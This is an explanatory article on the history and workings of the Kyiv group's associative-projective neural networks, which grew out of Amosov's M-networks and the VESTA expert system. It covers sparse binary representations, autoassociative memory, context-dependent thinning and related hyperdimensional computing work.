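Developers of expert systems usually interviewed a specialist and turned the answers into rules. With VESTA, specialists built the network themselves, and it was automatically converted into a decision-support system. This approach suited judgments such as "strong vibration is a serious reason to stop the pump", which people find easier to give than an exact limit.

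For example, an engineer might give "stop the pump" a link of 0.8 from "vibration", 0.5 from "heat" and −0.3 from "no spare pump". With vibration at 0.5, heat at 0.8 and no spare, the result is 0.40 + 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.50. If the system recommends stopping only at 0.6 or above, it will advise keeping the pump running. An engineer who would have stopped it can raise the link from "heat" to 0.7, which brings the result to 0.66, and then check whether the system still gives the right advice in earlier cases.

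Rough estimates are less of a problem here than in a model of the mind. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1979 that weighted sums often predict outcomes better than experts' judgments, even when the weights are crude. This supports the general approach but is not evidence of VESTA's accuracy. Testing that would require comparing its advice with the outcomes of cases that the expert had not used to adjust the network.

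VESTA also avoids the objection that calling a node "danger" does not ensure that the network represents danger, because the person who reads VESTA's advice already knows what vibration and heat are. The labels only have to help that person build the network and find the links that produced a bad answer, which they can do whether or not the human mind contains nodes of the same kind.

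## How did associative-projective neural networks develop from this work, and how do they operate?

An associative-projective neural network (APNN) represents each concept as a pattern over thousands of units, whereas an M-network uses a single node. Kussul's group in Kyiv developed the architecture in the late 1980s and early 1990s. An APNN consists of modules that store patterns and combine them into patterns for more complex things, such as a scene with several objects. Each pattern is a long binary vector with few ones, called a sparse binary distributed representation (SBDR).

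### Why the group gave up one node per concept

In *Building large-scale hierarchical models of the world with binary sparse distributed representations*, Rachkovskij and Kussul (2000) acknowledge that localist networks are easy to interpret and build by hand, and take little computation to simulate on toy tasks. Problems appear when a network has to represent the real world. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a localist network that already has nodes for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* but still needs a new node, with new links, for each of the combinations *abc*, *abd* and *acd*.

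Distributed patterns avoid this problem because there are so many of them. A vector of length 10,000 with 100 ones can take more than 10²⁴¹ different forms.

Because no single unit has a meaning by itself, researchers can no longer estimate the links by hand, as they did in Amosov's heuristic modeling. The network has to build its patterns by fixed rules and learn its connections. The robot trials had already led the department toward trainable networks.

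### The people who made the change

Kussul trained as an engineer in Leningrad, worked at a machine-building plant in Bryansk and joined the Institute of Cybernetics in 1967, according to Rachkovskij's 2016 entry on him in the *Encyclopedia of Modern Ukraine*. In 1969 he and Amosov published a paper on a possible structure for the amplification-inhibition system.

The bibliography that Rachkovskij and Kussul compiled shows how the group's interests changed over the next two decades. A. D. Goltsev wrote a thesis in 1976 on how neurons organize into assemblies, which are groups that excite one another. Kussul's 1980 dissertation was on neuron-like networks for controlling robots. In 1987 Kussul and T. V. Fedoseyeva were using assemblies to recognize sounds, and in 1990 Dmitri Rachkovskij finished a dissertation on multilevel assembly networks. Kussul, Rachkovskij and T. N. Baidyk presented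 the APNN at a conference in Nîmes in 1991.

The department switched over gradually. VESTA, its program for expert knowledge, still used nodes whose meanings the experts chose, and in 1991 Kasatkin and Kasatkina published a paper on a neural-network expert system.

### How much came from Amosov?

The overlap between the researchers who worked on M-networks and those who worked on associative-projective neural networks is well documented. Kussul became head of a department at the institute in 1989, and he co-wrote the 1991 book on neurocomputers and robots with Amosov, Baidyk, Goltsev, Kasatkin, Kasatkina and Rachkovskij.

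It is harder to establish that the ideas came from M-networks. In *The implementation of the ideas of Academician N. M. Amosov*, Kasatkina, Kasatkin and colleagues (2013) presented the later neural-network technologies as realizing his ideas. All four authors had written the 1991 book with him, and 2013 was the centenary of his birth, so they had reasons to emphasize his influence.

One technique drawn from Amosov's work limits the total activity in a network. Without such a limit, neurons that excite each other tend to all become active. *Neural Distributed Autoassociative Memories* (Gritsenko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2017) cites Amosov's 1967 book, along with another work, for the solution of applying the same bias to every neuron. This works similarly to the amplification-inhibition system, but leaves a whole pattern active instead of one winning node.

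The group's aims also resemble Amosov's. *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part II* (Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues, 2021) describes the APNN as a plan for a hierarchical model of the world like the one that presumably exists in the brains of people and higher animals. The model includes feelings as well as objects and events. Researchers have also proposed using SBDR to store an agent's possible behavior as triples of a present situation, an action and the resulting situation, each with an evaluation and a cost. Amosov thought people chose their actions in much the same way.

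The APNN's method of storing knowledge came from outside Amosov's work. The Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb described cell assemblies in 1949, and David Willshaw and colleagues in Britain published a memory with one-bit connections in 1969. The APNN's goal came from Amosov, and its control of activity probably did too, but its nodes no longer had individual meanings, which had been the defining feature of M-networks.

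### Modules and levels

Each APNN module handles one kind of information at one level of complexity. A network may have separate modules for vision, hearing, touch, movement, language and planning. The lowest modules supply patterns for basic features. A higher module builds its patterns from those of lower modules or other senses, so a pattern for "wolf" might combine a shape with a howl. Projective connections carry patterns between modules, and associative connections store them within a module.

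This arrangement gives the network its part-whole hierarchy. In a text, for example, letters make up words, words make up sentences and sentences make up paragraphs. The vector for a sentence is as long as the vector for a letter, so every module can use the same operations.

A class-instance hierarchy runs from the general to the particular, for example from dog to spaniel to a spaniel named Rover. It forms entirely within the memory of a single module.

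### How a module completes a pattern

Each module has an autoassociative memory, which restores a complete stored pattern from a partial or noisy one. Its units add up weighted inputs, as an M-network's nodes do, but each unit is either on or off and turns on if the sum reaches a threshold. The memory repeats this step until the pattern stops changing. In the simplest learning rule, storing a pattern sets the connection between each pair of active units to 1, and any connection already at 1 stays there.

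In the earlier eight-unit example, units 1, 3 and 6 represent "wolf" and units 1, 3 and 7 represent "dog". After storing both patterns, the memory receives only units 3 and 6. Units 1, 3 and 6 each get an input of 2 (counting each unit's connection to itself), while unit 7 gets 1. A threshold of 2 therefore restores the whole "wolf" pattern.

Such a memory can store many more patterns when they are sparse, because each one uses few connections. Gritsenko and colleagues report an experiment by Baidyk, Kussul and Rachkovskij in which a network of 4,096 neurons stored up to 7,000 vectors and retrieved them from noisy versions. With dense vectors, in which half the components are ones, the memory that John Hopfield proposed in 1982 holds about 0.14 vectors per neuron, or about 570 in a network of that size.

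### Core and fringe

The same memory can form general concepts if its connections record how often units are active together. Suppose each stored pattern adds 1 to the connections among its active units. After the memory stores "wolf" and "dog", the connection between units 1 and 3 has a strength of 2, while the connections from unit 1 to units 6 and 7 each have a strength of 1.

If only unit 1 is now active, units 1 and 3 each receive an input of 2, and units 6 and 7 each receive 1. A threshold of 2 activates only units 1 and 3, the core of the assembly, which represents what wolves and dogs have in common. Lowering the threshold to 1 also activates units 6 and 7, the fringe, which represents what is specific to each animal. Recalling the wolf in particular requires part of its fringe to be active at the start. If units 1 and 6 are active, a threshold of 2 activates units 1, 3 and 6 but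 not unit 7.

An associative-projective network can form classes without having them specified in advance. When many stored patterns share features, those features form a core, even if no single pattern consists of the core alone. In an M-network, the class would have needed its own node.

A one-bit connection cannot record how often two units have been active together, so the group made learning random. Each time two units are active together, the connection between them switches on with a fixed probability. If that probability is 0.2, a pair that occurs together in ten examples has an 89% chance of being connected, compared with 20% for a pair that occurs together once. Cores, whose units often occur together, therefore become more densely connected than fringes.

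Baidyk and Kussul tested this rule in 1992 on a network of 4,096 neurons, with cores of about 60 neurons and fringes of 60 to 140. They tried to restore a core from part of itself, a core from part of its fringe, and a core with its full fringe from the core and part of the fringe. The last task was the hardest, and they proposed a special learning rule to make fringes more stable. Capacity also fell substantially when the stored vectors resembled one another. Most concepts in a model of the world resemble others, so capacities measured with random vectors overestimate how much such a model can store.

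### Combining patterns by thinning

A module also has to combine patterns without losing track of which ones belong together. The simplest method, putting a one wherever any input has a one, loses this information. For example, a scene with a black wolf and a white sheep gets the same vector as a scene with a white wolf and a black sheep, because both combine "black", "wolf", "white" and "sheep". Researchers call this the superposition catastrophe. The combined vector also has more ones than its inputs, so after a few levels it would no longer be sparse.

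Rachkovskij and Kussul (2001), in *Binding and Normalization of Binary Sparse Distributed Representations by Context-Dependent Thinning*, deal with both problems by removing some of the ones in a way that depends on the whole combination. The group had used the procedure since about 1990 under the name "normalization". For input vectors X₁ to Xₘ, the network first forms

Z = X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ … ∨ Xₘ

where ∨ means OR, applied to each position separately. It then shuffles the positions of Z in K different ways. These shuffles, or permutations P₁ to P_K, are random but fixed in advance. The thinned vector is

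⟨Z⟩ = (Z ∧ P₁Z) ∨ (Z ∧ P₂Z) ∨ … ∨ (Z ∧ P_KZ)

where ∧ means AND. A one in Z survives if at least one of the shuffled copies also has a one in that position.

For example, if Z combines five random vectors of length 10,000 with 100 ones each, it has about 490 ones rather than 500, because some coincide. About 4.9% of its positions hold a one, so each shuffled copy preserves about 4.9% of the ones in Z.

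| Permutations (K) | Ones left in the result | Ones left from each input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 5 |
| 2 | 47 | 10 |
| 3 | 69 | 14 |
| 4 | 89 | 18 |
| 5 | 109 | 22 |

Four or five permutations bring the result back to roughly 100 ones, the same density as the inputs, so the next level can use it in the same way.

The resulting vector still resembles its inputs. With four permutations, it shares about 18 ones with each input but only about one with an unrelated vector, so a module can find the inputs by comparing the result with the vectors in its memory. In most other schemes, a bound vector does not resemble its inputs, and a system has to reverse the binding to recover them.

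Which 1s survive from an input also depends on the other inputs combined with it. If one of the five inputs changes, about 15 of the 18 surviving 1s from an unchanged input stay the same, but only about 6 do if all four of the other inputs change.

Combining fewer vectors takes more permutations. With just two inputs, such as "black" and "wolf", Z has 199 ones and each permutation keeps only 2% of them, so it takes about 35 permutations to get back to 100. About half of the ones for "wolf" then remain, and about 36 of those 50 would also remain if "wolf" were combined with "white" instead. The codes for a black wolf and a white wolf therefore differ, though fairly modestly. Fewer permutations would make the codes differ more but leave fewer ones.

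Thinning does not depend on order, so it gives the same vector for "wolf chases sheep" and "sheep chases wolf" if it combines only those three words. The network can distinguish them by first combining "wolf" with a vector for "chaser" and "sheep" with a vector for "chased".

### Applications and hardware

During the 1990s the group applied its networks to image textures, sounds, word roots, handwriting in technical drawings and the selection of interesting texts. In 1999 Kussul and Kasatkina described a system for reading continuous handwritten words. This range of uses shows how general the group believed the method to be, but not how well the networks performed each task.

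The group also built neurocomputers, machines designed to run neural networks quickly. This work grew partly out of robotics. In 1988 Kussul, V. V. Lukovich and V. N. Lutsenko published a paper on multiprocessor devices for controlling robots in natural surroundings. Sparse binary vectors suit simple hardware because OR, AND and shuffling need no multiplication. A fully connected memory of 4,096 neurons with one-bit connections takes about 16.8 million bits, or 2 megabytes.

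Tests on analogies give a better idea of performance. In one story researchers have used, the dog Spot bites Jane, causing her to flee. A story in which the cat Felix bites the mouse Mort and Mort flees has the same structure but different participants. People tend to recall stories with similar participants more easily than stories with only a similar structure, and comparisons of sparse binary vectors gave results consistent with this. Kleyko and colleagues report that, on the test stories of the leading models of analogy, the vectors retrieved somewhat more of the relevant stories and noticeably fewer irrelevant ones. Matching the participants in one story to those in the other was harder. Comparing vectors directly worked only in the simplest cases, and the methods that handled complex analogies relied on elaborate sequential steps.

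The work attracted foreign interest after the Soviet Union broke up. The American engineer Donald Wunsch reported on the region's research to a world congress in San Diego in *Neural Networks in the Former Soviet Union* (1994). By 1999 he had coauthored work with Kussul and Rachkovskij on a method for encoding vectors of real numbers.

In 1997 Kussul became head of a department at a new international center for information technologies in Kyiv. He later turned to micromechanics, including prototypes of tiny machine tools for "microfactories", and in 2009 published books in Mexico and New York that combined micromechanics with neural networks. He still worked with his former colleagues, and he and Baidyk co-wrote *A Binding Procedure for Distributed Binary Data Representations* (2005) with Rachkovskii and Slipchenko.

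### What the architecture leaves open

Nobody has modeled the whole APNN. Kleyko and colleagues, including Rachkovskij, who helped design the architecture, call this its main problem. They say it has no exact answer to how a system should extract objects and their parts from what it senses, or how it should decide which level an object belongs to. A wheel, for instance, has spokes and a rim as parts, but is also part of a bicycle. It is also unclear how to handle an object that belongs to several levels and modules at once, or how to recognize an object after it has turned or moved. They describe the modeling of cores and fringes as still fragmentary.

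These gaps concern the same step that Amosov's simulations skipped when a program switched on the "wolf" receptor directly. Thinning helps combine an existing vector for "wolf" with others, but it does not produce that vector from a camera image. A designer who assigns objects to modules by hand still decides much of what the network can represent, as the designer of an M-network did.

### Its place in hyperdimensional computing

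The APNN is now part of a field called hyperdimensional computing, or vector symbolic architectures, which studies how to compute with very long vectors. The first name dates from 2009 and the second from 2003, well after Kussul's group had published its architecture. Several researchers reached similar ideas independently around 1990. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, the best known of these, use vectors of real numbers, while Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes use binary vectors in which half the components are ones.

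Other researchers have adopted thinning. Kleyko and colleagues list a system that uses it to estimate a camera's movement. *Efficient Context-Preserving Encoding and Decoding of Compositional Structures Using Sparse Binary Representations* (2025), from the Technion in Haifa, aims to fix its weaknesses: it is slower than some rivals, ignores order and has no simple inverse. The Technion method still produces a sparse result that resembles its inputs, but it also encodes order and has a decoder that recovers the parts in sequence. The researchers also calculated the risk of false matches when a sparse vector is recognized by a partial match. For vectors of length 2,048 with 2% ones, the chance that a random vector shares half the ones of a given vector is below 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

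Much recent engineering uses operations other than thinning. *ImageHD* (2026), a system that lets small devices keep learning to recognize images, combines pairs of binary vectors with exclusive OR, which gives a one where exactly one input has a one. This takes a single step and a second application undoes it, which avoids two of thinning's drawbacks, but the result does not resemble its inputs. *Contextual Bandits for Resource-Constrained Devices using Probabilistic Learning* (2026) uses multiplication to combine vectors. *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations* (2025) works with vectors of integers, though it cites the Kyiv group's method for encoding numbers as sparse binary vectors.

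*HyperCam* (2025), a system for low-power cameras, uses a simpler code that resembles the Kyiv one. One version combines many items with a Bloom filter, a standard data structure that records each item by setting a few positions to 1 in a shared binary vector. Kleyko and colleagues point out that this is the same operation as the OR that forms Z, but HyperCam has no thinning step to record which items belong together. Burton Bloom published the filter in 1970, so HyperCam's use of it isn't evidence of influence from Kyiv.
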